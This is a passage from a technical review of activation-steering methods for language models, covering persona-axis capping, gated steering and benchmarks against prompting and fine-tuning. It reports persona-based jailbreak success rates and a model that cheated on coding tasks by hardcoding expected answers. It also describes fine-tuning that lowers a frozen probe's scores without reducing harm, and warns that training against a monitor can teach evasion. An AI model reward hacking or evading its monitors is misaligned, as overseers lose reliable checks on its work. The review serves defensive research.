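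Steering tests showed that the axis affects behaviour. Models steered away from the Assistant end invented human names and birthplaces, and stronger steering often produced mystical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end made models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which ask the model to play someone who would agree to a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, while the same harmful questions asked without a jailbreak got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

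### Drift in long conversations

To see whether models leave the Assistant character without a jailbreak, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas and projected the average activation of each reply onto the axis. Models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and with three simulated users.

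The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. A regression on the content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a broker of insider information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant range.

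Distance from the Assistant end is a warning sign of harmful answers, but it predicts them only weakly. The researchers asked harmful questions after 2,750 role-playing first turns. The correlation between the first turn's projection and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. For instance, the "angel" and "demon" roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

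### Activation capping

Activation capping stops the projection from falling below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1. Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit on the projection $h \cdot v$. If the projection is $-2$ and the threshold is 1, the minimum in the formula is $-3$, so capping adds $3v$ and the new projection is 1. If the projection is 4, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

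LiSeCo's formula gives the same push as capping when $W = v$ and the weighted sum has only a lower bound $\tau$. It then adds $(\tau - v \cdot h)\,v$ to any activation below the bound. The methods differ only in where the direction and threshold come from. LiSeCo uses a probe and the user's limit on its score, while Lu and colleagues use the axis and a percentile of observed projections. Capping guarantees a minimum position on the axis, but a user can't use it to limit a toxicity score to below 0.1, for example.

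The researchers tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 answers from the role-playing experiment. They also varied which layers they capped, and found that capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings used the 25th percentile, with 8 layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama (56 to 71 of 80).

With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. If the original success rate was between 65% and 89%, about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks still worked. Scores stayed about the same on four capability tests, and some settings raised them slightly. The tests were IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence.

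Lu and colleagues also replayed a few troubling conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user in distress talked about leaving the world behind. The original Llama endorsed the idea, while the capped one recognised signs of serious distress. In another, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind. Each replay reused the original user messages, so the later ones responded to text that the capped model had not written. These examples don't show how often capping would help real users.

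### How often the cap acts, and how its settings were chosen

The chosen threshold is close to the average projection of the Assistant's own replies. If ordinary projections are spread evenly around that average, the cap would act on about half of ordinary activations at the first capped layer. The main text of the paper doesn't report a measured rate. If the spread is also bell-shaped, the average push would be 0.4 standard deviations, counting activations the cap leaves unchanged as zero. On this estimate, the cap acts often but preserves capabilities because most of its pushes are small.

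Anyone reproducing the method should also check which end of the axis the percentiles are counted from. The axis points towards the Assistant, so the Assistant's average should be high in a collection made up mostly of role-play. The paper places it near the 25th percentile, which makes sense only if the count starts from the Assistant end. A threshold at the 25th percentile counted from the other end would be much looser.

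The researchers chose the settings by their results on the jailbreak prompts and the four capability tests, then reported the best setting's scores on the same prompts and tests. The main text describes no separate set of prompts for the final measurement. The reported trade-off therefore probably looks somewhat better than it is, but luck can't explain most of the drop in the harmful rate, because with 1,100 prompts the random error is only about 1.4 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that all the jailbreaks worked by changing the model's persona. A jailbreak that gets a harmful answer while the model stays in its Assistant character might never trigger the cap.

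Thresholds can also come from two groups of examples. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares activations from coherent descriptions of a concept with those from text that acts it out, and sets the threshold midway between the tails of the two distributions.

### Capping against constant addition

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared capping with constant steering in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Without steering, it cheated on 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted ones.

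The researchers built one of their directions from labelled passages of the model's reasoning. Some passages show the model deciding to cheat and others show it deciding not to, but they have something in common because both kinds usually come just before it acts. To remove this shared part, the researchers built a direction for each decision and subtracted the direction for not cheating from the one for cheating. They also noticed that the projection tended to fluctuate shortly before the model cheated. A cap suits such spikes because it can act on single tokens.

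Capping cut cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the solve rate. Constant addition cut cheating to 0% and raised the solve rate to 82%. The researchers had trained the vector for addition by gradient descent to make honest decisions more likely and cheating less likely, and they trained a separate vector for capping. All the tasks were programming problems, so the test was unlikely to reveal any harm that constant steering might do to unrelated conversations.

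The directions also reduced cheating on written tasks outside programming, but the thresholds didn't transfer, so Meek and colleagues had to set aside 91 of the 400 new examples to choose new thresholds. Constantly adding a trained vector again worked best.

### Going back a few tokens

A monitor may raise the alarm only after the model has written something wrong, and steering the next token leaves the mistake in the text. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, deal with this by deleting recent tokens. Their method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), works in three steps:

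1. The model writes normally while probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability $p$ that the answer has gone wrong.
2. If $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$, the software deletes the last 10 tokens.
3. The model continues from there with a steering strength of $p\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed maximum. With $\alpha = 60$ and $p = 0.5$, the strength is 30. Steering then stays on until the end of the answer, with no further checks.

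The main experiments tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score well with truthful but uninformative answers.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Inference-time intervention, fixed strength on every token | 76.1 |
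| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB with a fixed strength after an alarm | 82.1 |
| FASB deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB without going back | 62.1 |
| FASB going back to the start of the answer | 81.6 |
| FASB checking the finished answer, then starting again | 82.0 |

Going back made a difference of 18 points. Restarting the whole answer worked slightly better but takes more computation. An operator who shows users the text as the model writes it would have to hold back at least 10 tokens, or users would see words disappear.

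The benefit of steering selectively is much less clear. With the threshold at 0, FASB steered every answer and still scored 78.2%, compared with 80.6% at its usual threshold of 0.4. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 gave 74.0% and 78.2%, so the 2.4-point difference could easily be noise. Most interventions at 0.4 also came at the first check, which sent the model back to the beginning of the answer, so in practice FASB was close to constant steering.

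The unsteered model gave informative answers 99.5% of the time. With FASB, the share was 84% even at a maximum strength of only 2, and it was also 84% with a threshold so high that FASB should rarely have acted. Something besides steering therefore probably differed between these runs and the baseline. This makes the drop from the baseline to FASB without backtracking weaker evidence than the gap between FASB with and without backtracking.

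### Strength set by distance from the data

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the data to decide how far to push. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as wanted and from prompts on which it doesn't, and take the difference between the averages as the steering vector $v$. They then reduce the activations to a few principal components and measure how far a new activation lies from the wanted group. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance $d$, which counts a difference for less along directions in which the group itself varies a lot. The strength is the largest one that keeps the activation within the group's normal range:

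$$\alpha = \max\{a : d(h + a v) \le \epsilon\}$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the wanted examples fall. If no steering strength brings the activation within $\epsilon$, the method moves it as close as possible.

Suppose the wanted activations are single numbers with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 95% lie between about 3 and 7. In-Distribution Steering raises an activation of 0 to 7, but it also raises an activation of 5 to 7, even though 5 is already typical. It therefore limits how far steering can go but still steers text that needs no correction.

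Vogels and colleagues tested their method on free writing, using six models and three tasks. Averaged over the models, it corrected 55% of the answers that had lacked the wanted behaviour, with a perplexity of 4.7. Constant addition at strength 1 had a net correction rate of 32%, with a perplexity of 4.3. Part of this gain may come from stronger steering rather than better-adapted steering. On Gemma-2-2B, the only model for which they report average strengths, their method's average strength was 1.5 to 4 times that of constant addition. They also tried only two constant strengths.

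They also tested MERA, which in their version uses the same projection as LiSeCo and capping. Its net correction rate was only 18%, at a perplexity of 7.7, and some of its answers broke down into repeated fragments. They had set MERA's threshold on a collection of spam text messages and then used it for every other task. The result is therefore stronger evidence about reusing a threshold than about the projection, and it is consistent with Meek and colleagues' need to choose new thresholds.

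### Strength set for each token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, adds a gate to an existing steering method. The gate is a probe at each layer that separates unwanted examples from neutral ones. Its output $g(h)$, between 0 and 1, multiplies the push:

$$h \leftarrow h + g(h)\,\lambda v$$

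With an overall strength $\lambda$ of 2, a harmless token with a gate value of 0.02 receives a steering strength of 0.04, while a toxic token with a gate value of 0.95 receives 1.9. The general version also works with methods that transform activations instead of adding a vector.

The researchers trained the toxicity gates on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The table gives the percentage of toxic output at settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3%. CAST, an earlier method, makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer.

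| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

The gate allows stronger steering because it applies little of it to ordinary text. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the start of a fairy tale about an old man, the model with constant steering switched to computer code. With DSAS, it continued the story, even though the overall strength was twice as high.

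*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* found no such advantage for DSAS. Averaged over 11 tasks, DSAS scored 76.6% on Llama-3.1-70B and fixed-strength steering scored 74.4%, and on the smallest model DSAS did slightly worse. However, the two studies measured different things. Every test prompt in these 11 tasks called for steering, so DSAS could not score higher by leaving other prompts unsteered. The researchers who made the comparison were also proposing a rival method.

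That rival, contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), learns the strength directly. It keeps a fixed direction $d$ and computes

$$h \leftarrow h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\,d$$

For each task, gradient descent fits the vector $c$ and the number $c_0$ using only ten prompts with model answers. The steering strength can be positive for one token and negative for the next. In one example, CLAS made one field of a structured record more positive and another more negative, while leaving the copied text unchanged.

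CLAS scored 88.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. Averaged over four models, it raised step-by-step mathematics from 42% to 76% but sentiment only from 86% to 87.5%, so a fixed strength is enough for some simple changes of tone. On Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS reached 72.4% with a random direction, while fixed-strength steering reached 65.1% with a proper one. Much of CLAS's success must therefore come from training the strength. The strength is trained only to make the training answers more likely, so operators shouldn't read it as a measure of how far the text has strayed.

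### Coherence in open-ended answers

A steered model can show the intended trait and still write badly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scored the trait and the writing quality separately. They used system prompts that told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. In one honesty scenario, the model had missed a security flaw in a code review, and the user asked about it.

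One study compared adding the same steering vector at every token with two rules that steer only when a token's activation falls below a probe's boundary. The first rule moves the activation to a target set by the average of the aligned examples. The second reflects it across the boundary, so activations farther below the boundary get a larger push.

This example shows how the rules differ. The boundary is at 0, the aligned activations have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and constant addition and DSAS both use a full push of 3. The DSAS gate is a sigmoid centred on the boundary.

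| Rule | Start at −4 | Start at −0.5 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant addition | −1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Capping at 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Move to the aligned average | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Reflect across the boundary | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DSAS | −1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

In single answers from Llama, all three of Herbster and colleagues' methods recovered much of the lost trait. Honesty reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion about 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. The coherence scores are similar partly because the researchers chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a good system prompt.

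The methods differed more clearly in longer conversations. Over 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion, constant steering made the model repeat itself heavily, both within a reply and from one reply to the next. The gated rules caused much less repetition and kept the trait. Constant steering also reduced scores on general capability tests the most. Reflection reduced them the least, while moving tokens to the target reduced them only when steering Llama towards honesty. Scoring the coherence of each reply separately would not have detected the repetition between turns, since each reply can be fluent by itself.

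A gate can also set how many layers to steer. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, rank the layers for each prompt, then add them one at a time and stop when a short trial run shows no further gain. They tested this method on two models with 8 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about personality traits. On Llama-3-8B, the gate steered 2.6 layers on average. It kept nearly all of the gain from always steering three layers and cut the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6. The trial runs take extra computation for every prompt.

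### What a gate saves and what it misses

Suppose constant steering spoils 5% of ordinary replies, or 50,000 in a million. A gate that wrongly turns steering on for 1% of ordinary replies would reduce that to 500, assuming steering still spoils 5% of the replies it is applied to.

But the gate also has to find the harmful replies. If it found only 43% of them at that false-positive rate, as McKenzie and colleagues' best probe did with high-stakes conversations, steering would correct 80% of those, or about 34% of all harmful replies. The replies it misses are not steered, whereas constant steering would still have acted on them. In FASB, making the gate stricter by raising its threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of truthful answers from 94% to 75%.

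Checking every token gives the gate more chances to catch a problem, but also more chances to steer by mistake, especially in long replies. Mistaken steering may be harmless if it is small, as it usually is just below a cap. A soft gate such as DSAS also fails more gently than a yes-or-no gate. When its probe can't tell the two classes apart, its output stays near 0.5, so it steers at a roughly constant half strength.

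Capping uses the same direction to monitor the model and to steer it, so it neither detects nor corrects harmful text whose activations look normal along that direction. A second monitor that reads the finished output could still catch such text.

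## Benchmarks against prompting and fine-tuning

An operator who wants to keep a model's text within some range can steer the model, but prompting or fine-tuning may also work. Most experiments so far have compared steering with no steering, or one steering method with another. Since 2025, several groups have run the same tests on activation methods, prompting and fine-tuning.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They drew 500 concepts from a public list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in these models. The list leans towards narrow concepts tied to particular words. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 replies that included the concept. As counterexamples, Gemma wrote another 72 replies without being asked to include it.

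In the detection test, each method had to identify the concept in new passages. Some passages deliberately used a related word in another sense to make the test harder. For instance, a text about the card game bridge might wrongly trigger a detector for bridges.

In the steering test, the models answered ten everyday instructions per concept in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for staying relevant to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

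$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, even though the average of its three scores is 1.33. If the same answer partly expressed the concept, it would score 1.5. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 values, used half of the instructions to choose the best value for each concept, and reported the score on the other half.

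The prompting method also had help from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a tailored instruction for each concept. The software put this instruction in front of the user's request. The steering scores below are averages over two layers for each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
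| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting steered best, followed by the methods that Wu and colleagues class as fine-tuning. Difference in means was among the best detectors but steered poorly. The linear probe detected just as well but hardly steered, which fits Shafran and Geva's finding that probe directions often have little effect on the output.

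The detection scores are less informative than they seem, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Telltale words were therefore enough to identify most of the answers. McKenzie and colleagues had to filter the same kind of clue out of their invented conversations.

The steering ranking also depends on how the methods are classified. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is an activation method in this report's terms. It matched prompting on the smaller model and beat LoRA on both models. AxBench is therefore strong evidence against simple steering vectors, but not against every way of editing activations.

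The task also favours prompting because the concept usually has nothing to do with the user's question. A prompt can tell the model to mention the concept anyway, whereas steering has to be strong to bring in an unrelated subject. The ranking can change for tasks such as keeping a reply polite or in Spanish. For negative sentiment, for instance, LiSeCo beat a written instruction.

### Interventions trained by gradient descent

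Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) learns the intervention from example replies instead of computing it from averages. Gradient descent adjusts a small set of new parameters while the model's weights stay frozen. LoReFT, the low-rank version, learns a subspace with a few dimensions and changes only the part of the activation that lies in it.

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1, which uses a single vector $w$ for both detection and steering. During training, each token gets the detection score $\max(0, w \cdot h)$, and every token then receives the same push:

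$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \max(0,\, w \cdot h_j)\right) w$$

The sum runs over the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. If four tokens score 6, 2, 0 and 0 and $k$ is 2, the push is $4w$. Training adjusts $w$ to make the example replies more likely under this push, and it penalises detection scores outside the top $k$. In use, the method adds the vector at a chosen strength. The trained vector detected about as well as a probe and steered more than twice as well as a difference-in-means vector, so training one direction for both jobs helped.

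All these methods need a new fit for each concept. Flow-based activation steering (FLAS), which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trains one network for all of them. The network is about the size of a transformer layer. It receives the current activation and a written description $c$ of the concept, and it computes a velocity $v_\theta$, which tells the software where to move the activation next:

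$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

The standard version of FLAS takes $N = 3$ steps. The flow time $T$ acts as the steering strength, and if $v_\theta$ were constant, the method would reduce to adding a fixed vector scaled by $T$. ODESteer also moves activations in small steps, but it needs examples of a new concept, while FLAS needs only a description in words.

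Jin and colleagues trained the network on about 16,000 concepts and varied $T$ at random between 0.5 and 2 to keep the strength adjustable. They also penalised the network for moving different concepts in the same direction. Without this penalty, the score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932. With a single step instead of three, it fell to 0.837. The pushes varied a lot between tokens, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

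On 100 concepts that were not in the training data, FLAS scored 1.015 with the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 with the larger model, compared with 1.091 for prompting. On this basis, Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently.

The first lead is large, but the second is only 0.022. Jin and colleagues estimate that, for the smaller model, the choice of 100 concepts alone can shift the average by 0.038. They also copied the prompting scores from earlier papers instead of running prompts on their own 100 concepts. They let FLAS write up to 256 tokens, twice the limit in AxBench, which gives a model more room to include the concept.

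### SteerScope

To detect side effects, AxBench measures only relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a broader benchmark, SteerScope, which applies 15 metrics to 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. One metric measures how strongly the text expresses the concept, and three cover other languages and dependence on training data. The other eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

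Yang and colleagues combine the eleven metrics by dividing each metric's decline by its full range and averaging the results. A composite score of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their full ranges.

No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect. A-PSR came closest. It combines a learned direction with a gate that sets the steering strength for each token, and it acts at every layer. Its training uses the same written instructions that the prompting method puts before the request. At its best overall setting, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

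The next table shows how three of the scores changed on English prompts, each on the 0-to-2 scale. Retention is the gain in the overall score in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, as a share of the gain in English.

| Model and method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss | Retention in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | | |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
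| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | | |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 95% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 83% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 88% |
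| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 70% |

Prompting lost the least relevance and fluency on both models, while A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly of these six methods. A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, gaining 0.95 against 0.84 on the smaller model and 1.18 against 1.03 on the larger. Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they count more kinds of damage.

SteerScope concludes only that no steering method beats prompting on both concept expression and side effects at once. An operator who needs the concept expressed more strongly than the prompt achieves might still prefer A-PSR. Another option is a blunter prompt, and SteerScope includes one, a fixed sentence telling the model to bring in the concept even if it makes no sense. On the larger model, this sentence gave a concept gain of 1.45, slightly above A-PSR's 1.41, but an instruction loss of 0.51 against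 A-PSR's 0.20, so the learned intervention kept answers more relevant at about the same concept strength.

The equal weighting of eleven metrics is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten under more than 99.8% of these weightings on both models. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, the share dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

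Methods that learn from the model's output generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute a direction from activations alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that gradient training gives feedback on the resulting text, which averaging activations can't do. But not every trained method did well. ODESteer, which like a probe learns to separate examples rather than produce them, raised concept expression by less than 0.05 on either model and lowered fluency by 0.17 to 0.18.

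### Why the two benchmarks disagree about FLAS

In SteerScope, FLAS raised the overall score by 0.62 on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger, well short of prompting on both. Much of the disagreement with Jin and colleagues probably arises because Yang and colleagues trained every method on the same 500 concepts. The number of concepts makes no difference to a method that learns each one separately, but FLAS improves with more of them. In a test by Jin and colleagues on the smaller model, FLAS overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. The comparison is inexact because Jin and colleagues scored FLAS on new concepts, whereas Yang and colleagues scored it on concepts from its training set.

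Training can't be the whole explanation, because the fully trained version of FLAS also lost to prompting in one test. *DIAL* (October 2026), which proposes a competing method, tested the network that Jin and colleagues had released for the larger model on the same 100 new concepts, but limited answers to 128 tokens. FLAS scored 0.987 and prompting 1.060. The flow time and the judge model were the same as before, so the shorter answers probably account for most of FLAS's drop from 1.113.

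The test conditions therefore seem to explain the lead on the larger model. The lead on the smaller model was more than ten times as large, and none of these studies repeated that test with a fully trained FLAS, so it may well be real. Even a clear win on the overall score would not contradict SteerScope's main finding, because that score covers only two of the eleven side effects.

### Editing probabilities and strengthening a prompt

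Editing the output probabilities also leaves the weights unchanged. An and colleagues favour tokens typical of the desired style, and divide each token's score by its standard error so that rare tokens don't dominate. At each step, they add a constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among those that are already likely. The best constant for reading level was 1.5, which would raise a token's probability from 10% to 33% if no other token were boosted.

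On Llama-3.1-8B, this method produced the requested reading level, out of three, 85% of the time, compared with 37% for prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77% and 57%. But these were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well prompting works on a modern chatbot. The method also can't control anything that depends on meaning rather than word choice.

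Classifier-free guidance, another method that works on probabilities, uses the prompt itself. It runs the model twice for every token, with and without the instruction, and combines the two distributions:

$$\pi_\alpha(v) \propto \pi_{\text{without}}(v)^{1-\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{with}}(v)^{\alpha}$$

Guidance at $\alpha = 1$ is ordinary prompting. If the instruction makes "thou" four times as likely relative to "you" at that setting, it makes it twice as likely at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 16 times as likely at $\alpha = 2$. On the larger Gemma model, guidance at $\alpha = 2$ scored 1.115 on the new concepts, compared with 1.060 for plain prompting, but it needs twice the computation for each token.

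*DIAL* trains a small network to imitate this guidance through the activations, so the model has to run only once. For each token, the network produces a direction and a threshold. The software then applies the same push as activation capping and adjusts the activation's length. Unlike capping, which uses one direction for every text, this method computes a new direction for each token from the written instruction and the recent text.

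At $\alpha = 2$, the method scored 1.036 on the new concepts, close to the score for prompting. Combining it with the prompt at $\alpha = 1$ raised the score to 1.218, higher than either alone. This is good evidence that steering can add to the effect of a prompt, though only as measured by the three-part overall score. SteerScope's wider set of side-effect tests has not yet covered the combination.

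Steering was a much weaker substitute for prompting when the instruction was exact. IFEval checks requirements that a program can verify, such as answering in a given format. Gemma met all the requirements of a request 73% of the time with prompting, 54% with steering alone and about 77% with both.

### Fine-tuning a model against its probes

LoRA and full fine-tuning learn from example replies. A probe can supply the training signal instead. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from September 2026, let models write their own replies, scored every token with a probe for harmful or dishonest text, and trained a LoRA add-on to lower the scores. With $z(h)$ for the probe's output, where a positive value means the unwanted property is present, the loss is

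$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term reaches zero once every token scores $-1$ or lower. The second keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

Training with a frozen probe reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models stayed harmful. Suppose harmful replies score 2 on average and harmless ones $-2$. Training can shift all the activations so that every score drops by 4. The harmful replies then score $-2$ on average and the probe no longer flags them, but the two groups are as far apart as before and the text is no safer. The researchers observed this kind of shift in the activations. Updating the probe after every training step made it harder to lower the loss this way, and the model's behaviour improved.

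One study compared probe training, which fine-tunes the model against updated probes, with steering and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. All three used the same examples and the same model, Mistral-7B, which has no built-in refusals. At a given level of general ability, probe training left the model less harmful than either contrastive activation addition or a method that projects activations into a region bounded by several probes. This held for every amount of training data. DPO caught up with probe training only at 5,000 pairs.

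However, the harmfulness score doesn't show what the models wrote in place of harmful replies. A probe can penalise a bad reply but doesn't specify what to write instead. The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted them, for example by answering a question about bombs with a chicken recipe, and many replies were broken text, particularly from Mistral. A garbled reply counts as harmless, so part of the trained models' advantage over steering may come from degraded output.

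Training for honesty worked more cleanly, raising Qwen3-14B's score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 while its replies stayed coherent. The experiment didn't compare this training with DPO or steering, so it doesn't show that the gain required fine-tuning.

Training a model against a monitor could also teach it to evade that monitor. After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes, which reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before. The model still contained the information, but the updated probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so an operator who trains a model this way has to refit every monitor that reads the same property. These probes were tested on texts from the same source as their training texts, but on MASK,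 a new honesty probe reached only about 0.7, about the same as a probe fitted before the model's training.

### Data, adjustable strength, reversal and cost

The choice of method can depend on its requirements as well as its quality. The next table compares what an operator needs in order to control a new property with each method.

| Method | What a new property needs | Changing the strength | Undoing it | Extra cost per request |
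|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | Rewording | Delete the instruction | Reading the extra tokens |
| Difference in means | Contrasting examples | One number | Stop adding the vector | Almost none |
| A-PSR | Examples, an instruction and training | One number | Switch it off | A small calculation at every layer |
| FLAS | A written description | One number | Switch it off | A small network run three times per token |
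| Classifier-free guidance | A written instruction | One number | Switch it off | A second run of the model |
| LoRA | Examples and training | Scaling the correction $BA$ | Remove $BA$ | None after merging $BA$ into the weights |
| Full fine-tuning | Examples and training | More training | Reload the old weights | None |

The entry under data for FLAS does not include the initial training. *DIAL* reports that this training took about 19 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 4 hours for the paper's own method. An operator must also repeat the training for every new base model.

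The trained methods depend heavily on the number of examples. Yang and colleagues report that with 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the larger Gemma model's overall score by 0.91, while LoRA raised it by only 0.09. In a separate test with all 144 examples, the gains were 1.18 and 0.69. Prompting raised the score by 1.06 with no examples. Prompting has the clearest advantage when labelled text is scarce.

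The main advantage of steering over prompting is adjustable strength. *DIAL* tested a prompt that told the model how closely to follow an instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2, and found that this gave no fine control. Its own method raised the concept score steadily from 0.20 to 1.42 as $\alpha$ went from 0.5 to 2. In AxBench, however, increasing the strength made answers less relevant with every steering method. The benchmarks also tested LoRA at only one strength, although an operator could scale its correction too, so they may understate what LoRA can do.

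Steering with a fixed vector adds almost no delay. Jin and colleagues found that FLAS took 39% more time per token on the larger model and 52% more on the smaller. *DIAL* reports a delay of only 12% to 19% on the larger model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In the same tests, guidance kept 86% of the normal output rate with one request at a time but only 41% with 256 at once, because the processor no longer had spare capacity for its second run.

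### How far the results carry over

AxBench and SteerScope use the same two models from 2024, and current models are far more capable. In AxBench, prompting scored 50% higher on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while difference-in-means steering did not improve. If that trend continues, prompting's lead over simple vectors would be larger today. However, two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and A-PSR and FLAS also improved with the larger model.

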